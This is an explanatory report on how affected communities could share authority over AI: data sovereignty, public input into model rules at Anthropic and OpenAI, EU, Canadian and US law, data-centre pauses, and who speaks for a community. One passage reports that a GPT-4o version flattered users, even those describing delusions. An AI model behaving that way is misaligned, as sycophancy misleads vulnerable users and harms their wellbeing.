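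Te Hiku argues that open data mostly help companies that already have engineers and computers, and that Māori need room to build their own tools before competing with them. It has used that room to build a transcription service, a pronunciation app and a synthetic voice. Other companies' tools still include te reo, as Whisper shows. Because Te Hiku's restriction on its data keeps the best data from those companies, their tools may produce poorer te reo than they could have.

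That defence works for Te Hiku because Te Hiku could build the tools itself. The open-data argument is much stronger for a group with no engineers and no grant, which may end up with a well-protected dataset that nobody uses. Such a group can still set different terms for different data. The hypothetical speakers' association could publish everyday conversation for anyone to use, charge companies for studio recordings, and keep the funeral songs to itself.

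## Can communities share authority over models built for general use?

A speakers' association that owns its recordings can decide who trains models on them. It has much less influence over a general-purpose model, which a developer trains on data from many sources and sells for uses nobody has listed. Partnership methods were developed for projects with one place and one purpose. UTOPIA's typographers knew they were working on tools for laying out newspaper pages, and the volunteers in Pittsburgh knew their algorithm would recommend where to take donated food. A chatbot with millions of users has no single purpose from which its developer could work out whom to invite.

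### Participation against scale

Elmqvist and colleagues summarise three differences between commercial AI and participatory projects from *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024). Companies develop centrally, while participatory projects spread the work over many places. Companies prefer publics they can define statistically, such as a sample balanced by age and income, while communities define themselves, as tenants do when they form an association. Companies value public input for its benefit to the product, while people in the participatory tradition think having a say matters in itself. This last difference resembles Costanza-Chock's distinction between practical and ethical reasons.

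The speed of AI development makes sharing authority even harder. According to *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, teams now collect data, train models and release them so quickly that it is unclear whether people outside those teams could participate meaningfully.

Young and colleagues think money could narrow the gap. Commercial AI grew because companies invested heavily in it, and participation would need comparable investment. Young wrote in Tech Policy Press that the tensions are deep but "not irresoluble".

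### A layer between the base model and the product

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) reviewed how developers of general-purpose models take in outside views, and placed each method on a scale from consulting people to letting them own the process. Paid raters who pick the better of two answers are only consulted. People who help write a model's rules are a little further along the scale, as are "red teamers", who attack a model to find its faults. But the developer still decides what to do with their work.

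Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two causes. The first is that companies have little reason to share control, since they answer to shareholders and often deny liability for what customers do with their models. A partnership with an advocacy group can also expose them to public criticism. The second is that the models are built for general use. A high-school teacher can judge what an AI tutor would do to a class, but has no special knowledge of whether a model should prioritize "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions".

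Releasing a model openly would not remove the ceiling on participation, because few organisations could afford to run or change a very large model, and the model would still be built for general use. Suresh and colleagues therefore propose a middle layer, which they call the subfloor, between the base model and the finished product. It would hold shared data, tests, adapted models and rules for one field, such as health care. A nonprofit, a union or a local government would own it.

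Their main example is software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. It has to handle many accents without repeating stereotypes or introducing medical errors. In their hypothetical case, a patients' organisation in a mostly Black community collects recordings of African American Language and asks for checks on maternal health. Another organisation, representing Asian-American immigrants, collects recordings of its members' accents and asks for checks on mental health. The organisations pool the recordings, use them to adapt one speech recognition model, and test it for both risks. Each hospital then decides with its own patients whether to use the tool.

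Hospitals can save work by pooling their tests. If, to use invented numbers, a proper test takes 50 hours of recordings from each of two communities, and 30 hospitals serve both, the hospitals would need 3,000 hours of recordings to test separately but only 100 to test together. They would also have more bargaining power as a group. A supplier might ignore one hospital's refusal of a new version that had failed the test, but 30 refusals would be harder to dismiss.

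In this arrangement the patients' organisations would decide which risks to test for and could set the pass mark. They would have no say in the base model's training data, and its developer could withdraw the version they had adapted unless they had their own copy. Suresh and colleagues' example from journalism would extend to the training data. News organisations and writers would pool their copyright claims, perhaps through a union, and demand that developers pay for their work or remove it.

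The finance example would transfer the least power. Cardholders would report payments that a fraud detector had wrongly declined, and working groups would turn the reports into guidance through the card industry's own standards body, but banks could ignore that guidance.

Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who is responsible when harm passes through three layers. A middle layer covering something as broad as the English language could become as remote as a company. The people with the most reason to take part may also have the least time to do so.

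Since 2024, nobody appears to have built a system in which several organisations jointly govern the data, tests and rules for many products in one field, though some projects have built parts of one. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a 2025 project in which journalists helped to design a language model that they would control. Divya Siddarth, who runs the Collective Intelligence Project, told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that her organisation had helped groups including the Grandmother's Collective and the Bhutan AI Society to adapt open-source models to their own values. These adaptations give each group its own model, but they don't create a body that sets terms for a whole field.

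Te Hiku Media's language platform comes closest, but it began years before Suresh and colleagues published their proposal. It governs tools for one language, and Te Hiku built most of them itself.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The large AI companies have mostly asked samples of the public how the base model should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let about a thousand Americans write the principles for a language model. The training method uses a "constitution", a list of plain-language principles that the developer usually writes, such as choosing the more respectful of two answers. A model applies these principles to pick the better answer from each pair, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce more answers like the ones it picked.

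A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the company did not track it. They also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without the filter had produced poor data. Only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT around that time, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

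Participants voted online to agree, disagree or pass on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

To choose among these, the researchers divided participants into two opinion groups based on their votes. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement could not pass unless at least 72.3 per cent of each group agreed. The figures below are invented and assume that group A contains 65 per cent of the participants.

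| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be polite | 95% | 90% | 93% | 0.86 | In |
| Put the common good first | 98% | 45% | 79% | 0.44 | Out |
| Answer with pictures where possible | 96% | 96% | 96% | 0.92 | In |

In the second row, the rule protects a minority that votes as a bloc. A simple majority vote would have adopted the statement. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the process is still a kind of majority rule, and for a small group that is true. The 4 per cent who object to pictures in each group cannot keep the statement out, even if they are blind and are the people it would hurt.

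The researchers started the vote with 21 statements of their own, including one that the AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". The 75 principles in the finished constitution do not include that statement, and Huang and colleagues do not explain why. The constitution does include a principle about accessibility for people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other the company's. The two documents shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. On a test for social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The two models did equally well at maths and general knowledge. Human raters found them about equally helpful and judged the company's model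 slightly more harmless, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

On questions from opinion surveys, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans than the company's model did, for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which people who ask for impartiality might well want.

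The experiment did fairly well if the aim was to hear from a representative public. The sample was large enough to show clear patterns, the researchers published the votes, and the model changed. But participants voted without talking to one another and saw no examples of how a principle would change a chatbot's answers.

The experiment did badly by the standard of design justice. Nobody sought out the people a chatbot was most likely to harm, and a sample that mirrors the country will contain few of them. The researchers chose the cut-off, merged and reworded the statements, and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Participants had no say in whether Anthropic would use their constitution in a product.

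### OpenAI's survey of its own rules

In 2023, OpenAI offered grants for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI. It set a demanding standard, defining a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group would exchange opinions, deliberate and "ultimately decide on an outcome", as Silicon Republic reported. The funded teams built video discussion tools, platforms for auditing models and ways of mapping beliefs, according to OpenAI. Suresh and colleagues found that many of the projects gave developers no explicit guidance on how to use the results.

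In 2025 OpenAI asked about a thousand people to help review its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and had to be able to read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, but did not read the Model Spec itself.

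OpenAI then had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure depends on which requests OpenAI chose and how the model interpreted the Model Spec. The model's earlier training on human preferences may also have brought its rankings closer to the participants'.

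OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, but turned down participants' wish for more tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many participants also wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research.

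The refusal on political content may well have been right. Participants had judged one answer at a time, and nobody had asked them to consider the effect of a million tailored messages before an election. But OpenAI could have explained this risk to them and asked again. It settled the matter in an internal review and did not check its final proposals with the people whose answers had prompted them. It also said that public input was less likely to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy than those lower down.

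*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) reports the reasons behind people's choices. Participants in the earlier survey had also rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset covers 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria, some of which contradict each other. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary in the answer, while others wanted an explanation of the Islamic context.

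Hitzig and colleagues made a short version with up to four compatible criteria per request, which they acknowledge often reflects the participants' dominant views. The full version keeps the unusual criteria but gives them less weight. When an answer meets a criterion, its score rises by the average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters. Many people rated each criterion prepared in advance, but when a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. A participant's own criterion can therefore add at most 10 points, the maximum rating, while a prepared criterion that 16 people rate at 6 adds 12.

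Hitzig and colleagues then tested the scores on 982 people, some of them new to the project. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking for about three-quarters of the pairs. They therefore predict a group's view better than an individual's, which is a drawback for someone whose needs differ from the group's. Hitzig and colleagues offer the data as a tool for examining models, and stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

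OpenAI staff still decide what goes into the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from different departments approve the final text. Outsiders can send feedback or take part in surveys, and the company says public feedback has led to many changes.

This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder. It also falls short of OpenAI's own 2023 definition, since participants neither exchanged opinions nor decided the outcome. The survey included people from more countries than Anthropic's experiment did, but its English requirement excluded most of the world's population, including people who might use a chatbot only in another language.

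OpenAI researchers wrote in 2026 that deciding which values AI systems should ultimately embody requires "societal deliberation and collective input". No exercise in collective input so far has obliged a company to accept the result.

### Where a community could come in

Companies build a general-purpose model in several steps, and outsiders could share in the decisions at each one. In 2026 the research group Metagov published a guide to these steps, edited by Nathan Schneider, who directs the MEDLab at the University of Colorado Boulder. According to MEDLab's *Collective Governance for AI*, talking about AI as a single thing encourages the belief that only the biggest companies can control it. The table below compares common practice with what shared authority could look like.

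| Step | What usually happens | What shared authority could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | The developer gathers text and images, often without asking | Writers or speakers license their work as a group and can withhold it |
| Writing the model's rules | Staff write them, sometimes after a survey | A rule changes only if an independent public panel agrees |
| Rating answers | Paid raters pick the answer they prefer | Affected groups decide what the raters should look for |
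| Testing | Outside experts report faults to the developer | Failing an agreed test blocks the release |
| Adapting the model to a field | A company adapts it for its customers | A union or patients' organisation owns the adapted model |
| Using a product | An institution buys it and informs people | The people affected can turn it down |

Ratings are easy to overlook because they seem like a technical matter. Siddarth gives the example of a version of GPT-4o that users found absurdly flattering, even when they described delusions to it. Raters compare answers within a single conversation, and many people prefer the answer that is nicer to them. A group of people who had been through a mental health crisis might have told the developer to check how users were doing after a month of such conversations.

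Siddarth does not want everyone involved in every decision about AI, and doubts that most people want that. Her colleague Zarinah Agnew warned on the same podcast that unless collective input becomes cheaper and faster, companies will be left with "democracy washing", a show of democracy without the substance.

Making input cheaper to gather would not by itself make developers act on it. Communities have some bargaining power over data that a developer needs and products that a buyer can refuse, but little over the base model's rules and ratings, which affect the most people. A hospital that turns down a transcription tool protects only its own patients, while a change to the base model's rules can affect every product built on that model.

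A middle-layer organisation could try to connect the two. In the hypothetical medical case, the 30 hospitals could agree to renew their contracts only if the base model's developer fixed the faults the patients had found in their tests by a set deadline. The patients would still not control the base model, but its developer would lose 30 customers if it missed the deadline.

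## Does any law require developers to involve affected communities?

Hardly any law requires the developer of an AI model to listen to patients, so the hospitals in that example would have to rely on their contracts. A few rules require organisations to seek the views of affected people, usually with an exception, but most of them apply to the organisation that uses a system rather than the company that builds it.

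| Instrument | Whom it binds | Stage | Must they hear affected people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 35 | Organisations planning high-risk uses of personal data | Before the use begins | Yes, "where appropriate" |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private users of high-risk AI | Before first use, from December 2027 | No, but they may |
| EU audit rules for very large platforms | The biggest online platforms and search engines | Risk assessment | Yes, to test assumptions about risk |
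| Council of Europe's HUDERIA method | Nobody | Any stage | No, it is an optional step |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Federal departments | Before launch | No, only experts |
| US memorandum of April 2025 | Federal agencies | Design, development and use | Yes, when appropriate, as end users or members of the public |
| US NIST risk framework | Nobody | Any stage | No, but it encourages this |

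None of these gives affected people a vote or a veto. Even where an organisation has to hear them, it makes its own decision.

### The EU's rights assessment

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system, from deployers, which use it in their work. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's credit or to price life and health insurance.

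Under the amended article, reproduced in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-risk AI Systems*, the deployer has to describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer then sends the results to a national regulator.

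A city housing office that plans to use AI to rank applicants for social housing could complete the whole assessment without speaking to any applicants. In similar cases, the office may also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's developer. If one city consulted its tenants, others might therefore reuse its assessment without consulting their own.

The Act mentions consultation only in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96* page, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of the groups a system is likely to affect. Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, compared all 180 recitals with the articles. They found twelve recitals that proposed contact between the organisations behind a system and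 the people who use it or are affected by it. Eight suggested informing people, and five suggested consulting or involving them (one suggested both). The articles mostly kept the duties to inform and dropped the rest. The only article that explicitly promotes stakeholder participation concerns voluntary codes of conduct.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to judge which remaining risks are acceptable. That judgment depends partly on values, and the people who will bear the risks have a stake in it, but the provider doesn't have to consult them. Ullstein and colleagues list 29 passages in the Act that developers could choose to use as occasions for participation. Hollanek and colleagues included stakeholder engagement in their compliance toolkit although the Act did not require it.

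The rights assessment was due to become compulsory on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, the only kind Article 27 covers, now start on 2 December 2027. The amendment also lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment and provides for an automated questionnaire, but it adds no duty to consult anyone.

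A few of the privacy professionals interviewed for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) had already worked on fundamental rights assessments, and two named the Dutch method they had used. One interviewee's organisation had one team attack its AI systems and another defend them, to find risks to people's rights. That can expose technical faults, but the testers may never think of a harm that an applicant for social housing would mention immediately.

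### Two stronger European duties

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is older than the AI Act and has a stronger requirement to consult affected people. An organisation that plans a risky use of personal data has to assess the effects and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. This duty can apply directly to a developer that trains a model on personal data. But the organisation itself initially decides whether seeking views is appropriate, and it can go ahead after hearing objections.

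The audit rules under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, are more specific about whom to approach. According to *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), they require very large platforms to test their assumptions about risk with the groups most affected. A video platform that believes its recommendations do teenagers no harm would have to check that belief with teenagers or people who represent them. This step is easy to miss. The designers of the toolkit in *Click, Branch, Audit* themselves relied on assumptions about stakeholders' skills and knowledge where they lacked detailed insight.

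### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, offers more detailed advice on whom to involve and how. Its *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) sets out a method called HUDERIA. Companies and governments may use it, but it has no legal force.

Engagement takes five steps. The team works out whom the system could affect, considers how its own members' backgrounds might limit their view, sets objectives, chooses a method that suits the people concerned, and carries it out. In the first step, it should consider people who face greater risks, are especially vulnerable, or have little influence over the system. This comes close to the design justice principle of centring those most affected. But the team or the responsible authority decides whether to engage people at all, and how.

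The usual order of work also limits what participants can influence. A team normally begins with a risk analysis, in which it considers whether AI suits the problem and provisionally decides the most important question, whether to build or use the system. Participants join after that, unless the team changes the order, which the method allows. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) announced supporting material for the risk analysis in February.

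The Council of Europe has a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed the EU as the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified it. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, so ratification is unlikely to give Europeans much more of a say than the Act does.

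### Canada and the United States

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before an automated system goes live. The assessment places the system on one of four levels. Software may decide alone at the lowest level, but a human has to make the final decision at the top two. Systems at the highest level also need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The directive also covers software that only helps an officer decide, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

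From the second level up, outside experts, such as academics, officials or researchers from nongovernmental organisations, must review the system, and the department must publish at least a summary of their findings. The people whose cases the system will decide get a notice, an explanation and a way to appeal, so they can challenge individual decisions but have no collective say in the design. The impact assessment has a section on consultation. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, one theme in the feedback was a wish for public participation in decisions on government AI policy. The Secretariat responded in part by adding Indigenous groups to the list of stakeholders in that section. The longer list may remind officials whom they could consult, but they still don't have to consult anyone.

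In March 2024, a memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about AI systems that affected people's rights, and to use what they heard in their decisions. A new administration replaced it in April 2025 with a memorandum that instead requires agencies to consult end users and the public about "high-impact" AI, when appropriate.

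The change in wording could matter. If an agency uses AI to flag suspicious benefit claims, the end user is the caseworker, just as the airport scanner's user was the officer. Claimants are still members of the public, but the agency no longer has to seek out their feedback specifically. Under both versions, the agency considers the feedback and makes the decision.

American companies have no general duty to involve affected communities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, encourages stakeholder engagement in its 2023 risk management framework, but the framework is voluntary. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act, most recently in June 2025 according to Ullstein and colleagues. The bill would require developers to "meaningfully consult" relevant stakeholders, including through participatory design. Unlike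 the EU's and Canada's assessments, it would bind developers, but they would still only have to consult.

### Making payment conditional

A public body that buys AI can demand things the law does not, because it can refuse to pay. Canada's directive, for example, requires a department that uses proprietary software for automated decisions to obtain every released version and keep the right to test the system for an audit, investigation or court case. The department may also authorise outside parties to carry out the review, so it could let an expert chosen by a claimants' organisation examine the software. The clause does not give the claimants any part in the decision to buy it.

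Many officials would need help to write and use stronger terms. In 2026 the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, trained more than 30 staff from ten cities, about three per city, in four online sessions on community-engaged AI. They learned how to include residents in evaluating and monitoring a system, according to the institute's *Strengthening Public-Sector Capacity for Responsible AI Development* (2026). Whether residents get a say then depends on these staff and on whether their colleagues listen to them.

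Funders can also set conditions. The NIHR, which funds health research in Britain, expects applicants for research grants to explain how they will involve patients and the public. This prompts teams to plan for involvement before a project's design is final. But a team can write a persuasive plan and neglect it once the grant arrives, unless the funder checks.

Paying in stages would help. Suppose a funder gives £400,000 to the developer of the hypothetical repairs chatbot, but holds back a quarter until the tenants' association confirms that the developer has kept its agreement. A developer that skipped the partnership would save the £27,630 budgeted for it and lose £100,000. This would also give the association power over the developer, so the agreement would need to define a breach and specify who settles disputes.

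### Where residents can do more than comment

The companies that train large models can avoid most of these duties, but they usually need a local authority's approval to build data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Local planning decisions can therefore stop construction altogether. Article 27 does not help people who live near a data centre because, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out, it does not require a rights assessment for every data-centre investment.

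On 6 October 2026 the city council in Raleigh, North Carolina, voted 7–1 to pause approvals for certain large data centres for six months, according to Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*. Residents had asked how the city would protect working-class neighbourhoods and give them a real voice. Elsewhere in the state that year, Durham County adopted a nine-month pause and Orange County a one-year pause, and Charlotte extended its own to as late as October 2027. These pauses bind developers on a community's behalf, which no AI-specific instrument in the table does. Councillors vote on them rather than residents, as they do under city surveillance ordinances like Oakland's, and councillors can lift a pause or let it expire.

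A pause gives residents time to negotiate a community benefit agreement. In this contract, the developer promises benefits such as local jobs, noise limits or money for a neighbourhood fund, and community groups promise to support the project or stop opposing it. If the groups sign the contract themselves and can enforce it in court, they have reached partnership on Arnstein's ladder. They have more bargaining power before the council approves the project, because the developer has much less reason to offer anything afterwards.

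Residents also need information that the developer often holds, and site-level figures such as water use are frequently unavailable. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues built an AI tool to help people examine the evidence about data centres. They collected 107 documents for it, 77 of them corporate reports and disclosures, along with 44 public comments from three counties. Fifteen people then played residents preparing for a town hall meeting. Many would accept a data centre only with safeguards, such as published figures on water use or a benefit agreement. They were not facing a real proposal, so the study can't show what residents would accept in practice.

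A county could use its planning powers to limit a data centre's noise and water use, but those powers don't cover the models a company trains there or their effects on people elsewhere. A company can also look for a site in a county with no pause on new data centres.

### A citizens' track

There is no planning authority for AI models themselves, and the biggest developers work across borders. Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give ordinary people a place in international AI governance through community assemblies and global citizen deliberation. Participants would learn about an issue and discuss it before forming a view, unlike the people who voted on Anthropic's public constitution. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, runs the secretariat for now, and about thirty organisations support the campaign, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Ugandan Women in AI.

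In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper and held events in Geneva. At the end of that month it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it held workshops, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. The campaign has gained supporters and a platform, but it announced no formal role in the UN process in its published updates to early September. The Global Dialogue is a place for governments to talk, so even a guaranteed seat there would let citizens influence the discussion but not any developer. A town could use the toolkit sooner, for instance before its council votes on a data centre.

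## Who speaks for a community, and why should the most affected lead?

A residents' association and a randomly chosen citizens' assembly could both claim to speak for a town, and they might give its council opposite advice about a data centre. Anyone who wants affected people to share authority has to settle who may speak for them. They also have to explain to other citizens why the people most affected should get more say.

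### When a few people speak for many

In the hypothetical chatbot project, the landlord might have 900 households, with 180 in the tenants' association and 25 people turning up to elect its chair. The chatbot cannot go live without the association's signature, so a chair elected by 25 people signs for 900 households. Turnout in council elections can be poor too, but non-voters there were entitled to vote, while 720 of these households were not. Tenants who work nights, speak little English or expect to move soon are less likely to join, and they may have the most trouble with the chatbot.

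Leaders can also differ from the people they speak for. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes how a journalist, Helen, offered to hand over a story because Táíwò is Black and Helen is not. Neither had lived in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen had in mind. Táíwò's parents had entered the United States under a law that favoured skilled workers, and their advantages helped their child into advanced classes and then university. Those advantages also made it likely that Helen would be talking to Táíwò rather than to someone from such a neighbourhood.

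Táíwò calls the general problem elite capture, meaning that a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources. It doesn't require bad faith. A company that wants a disabled person on its AI advisory board will look for one who can read a technical report, take an afternoon off and talk easily to executives. That person may well spot faults that nobody else in the meeting would, and Táíwò accepts that deferring to such people is often an improvement. But few disabled people who live in institutions or cannot find work would be invited. Deference can also let everyone else avoid responsibility. If the company's tool later harms people, the company can say that its disabled adviser approved it.

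Researchers in international development had met similar problems. *Participation: The New Tyranny?*, a 2001 collection edited by Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari, asks whether participatory projects override legitimate local bodies, whether group discussion strengthens people who are already powerful, and whether participation displaces methods that would work better. One contributor, the anthropologist David Mosse, drew on a farming project in western India where villagers tended to ask for what they thought the project could supply. Community members may likewise tell an AI developer that they need AI because they think that is what the developer can supply.

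### How well design justice answers this

Costanza-Chock recommends working with organisations that marginalised people lead and that are accountable to them. This has clear advantages over picking individuals, because members can vote out a bad chair and an organisation can keep a record of what a developer promised two years ago. The theory behind design justice also implies a risk of elite capture. If race, class, gender and disability interlock, as Collins argues, a group's leaders will often be better off in some respect than its other members, so a careful partner will ask who is missing.

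An organisation can speak for a community only if it is accountable to the people it represents. Many advocacy charities have donors and trustees but no voting members. Some affected people have no organisation at all. For example, claimants wrongly flagged by a fraud detector may not know that others were too.

The developer usually chooses the organisation, too. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that as long as developers decide whom to include, participation looks democratic but is still arbitrary power. It also finds that public bodies have become very good at recording what communities say without letting it restrict them. A council or funder could instead choose the partner after an open call. The agreement could also require a ballot of all 900 households on whether to release the chatbot, leaving smaller decisions to the association. *The urban right to AI* accepts that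 organised interests can take over participation and that local discussion can exclude people. It recommends training participants and setting explicit rules for the bodies they sit on.

Táíwò proposes building new institutions instead of changing who speaks in the old ones, and gives the example of Flint, Michigan. The city switched its water supply to the Flint River in April 2014, and within about a month residents were complaining of discoloured, foul-smelling water. The state's environment department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. It later produced a report that showed lead levels within the legal limit only because it left out two contaminated samples. Residents handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and found outside scientists with the laboratories to test the water. The results exposed the official report as misleading, and the residents'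 campaign eventually won a $600 million settlement from the state.

Any household in Flint could collect a water sample to test for lead, and the result didn't depend on who collected it, so nobody had to decide who spoke for the city. Representation matters more for questions of values, such as what a chatbot should refuse to discuss.

### Four workshops in Hawaiʻi

Even if nobody has taken control of a group, its members will not all know the same things. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues worked with 22 educators from two public elementary schools on the island of Oʻahu. Hawaiʻi requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and teachers there increasingly use chatbots to prepare lessons. In four one-hour workshops in March 2025, the team showed the educators material from ChatGPT and Gemini, then asked them to sketch tools for auditing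 it.

One example was a maths puzzle for Honolulu schoolchildren about friends picking pineapples. Most participants found it offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, but some in the second workshop saw no bias. Participants in that workshop also had not heard of the ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, which an AI-generated picture had misrepresented. A Native Hawaiian participant in the fourth workshop said that new teachers from the US mainland would use the picture "without thinking twice". If the second workshop's four participants had been their school's audit panel, they might well have approved the picture unanimously.

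Zhao and colleagues conclude that on cultural questions some people's judgments should carry more weight than others'. In the tool they propose, a newcomer can flag a doubtful answer and a more experienced member of the community reviews it. They warn that this could put most of the work on marginalised members. They suggest letting people take on more responsibility as they earn trust, though someone has to decide who has earned it.

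The experts may also disagree. Participants explained that a Hawaiian proverb can have several interpretations, so they wanted to see who wrote a source and who taught its author. That would show readers whose interpretation they were getting without telling them which to prefer.

Workshop participants disagreed most clearly about who should govern such a tool. Those in the first workshop were interested in letting each school decide, those in the third wanted no government or political involvement, and those in the fourth favoured state education officials. A developer who had met only one of these groups could have reported its view as the community's.

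Knowledge of Hawaiian culture doesn't answer every question about a Hawaiian classroom. Some study participants objected that AI-generated pictures of a Hawaiian classroom showed only Polynesian children, and one guessed that 30 per cent of the pupils at their own school were white. On that point, a white pupil's parent may have as good a claim to speak as a cultural expert. Opinions probably vary more than the study found, since its participants were volunteers and did not include pupils, administrators or cultural practitioners.

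### The case for putting the most affected first

Many people who argue for giving affected people priority start from what affected people know. Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”*, argue that the people closest to a harm are often the first to recognise it and the last to be believed. This happened in Flint. Styles and colleagues want these people to have the right to interrupt a system before the harm spreads.

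Styles and colleagues' main example is from Austin, Texas, where Styles's organisation, Measure, held five meetings with about 409 residents in 2025 and 2026. They call the residents co-governors and say that the resulting briefs directly informed recommendations on the city's AI policy. They do not say that the city had to follow the briefs, so on Arnstein's ladder this looks like consultation. The argument from knowledge, like Costanza-Chock's practical reason, gives developers a stronger reason to ask people than to let them decide. Patients, for example, have the right to refuse an operation because it is their body, not because they know where it hurts.

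A second possible reason for the most affected to lead is that they stand to lose the most. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have proposed that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. Suppose a scoring system could cost 200 tenants £5,000 each and save 20,000 taxpayers £3 each. The tenants have £1 million at stake and the taxpayers £60,000, so under this rule the tenants should prevail, although the taxpayers outnumber them a hundred to one. But if each taxpayer stood to save £100, the taxpayers would have £2 million at stake and would prevail, so proportional power doesn't always protect the most affected.

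A third reason concerns power. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In Young's account, people are dominated when others can set the conditions they act in and they cannot do the same in return. Wielinga and Buijsman think search engines and social media feeds dominate millions of people in this way, as do the fraud detectors that Dutch civil servants have adopted without a decision by elected politicians. Young also argued that oppressed groups need guaranteed representation, because a dominant group's outlook otherwise passes for neutral. Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that affected people should have a voice and that decision-makers should give it due weight, even if this does not improve the result. Advocates of design justice go further and want the most affected to lead.

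They also cite research in which people were more satisfied with a decision, even an unfavourable one, when they thought the procedure was fair. Min Kyung Lee, who led the Pittsburgh food rescue study, and four colleagues tested this with an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. People may have valued the power to change the result even when they didn't use it. Or, as Wielinga and Buijsman allow, the discussion may have convinced them that the division was already the best available. A sense of fairness cannot justify a procedure on its own, because people could also feel that a well-run sham was fair.

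### Equal citizens and elected institutions

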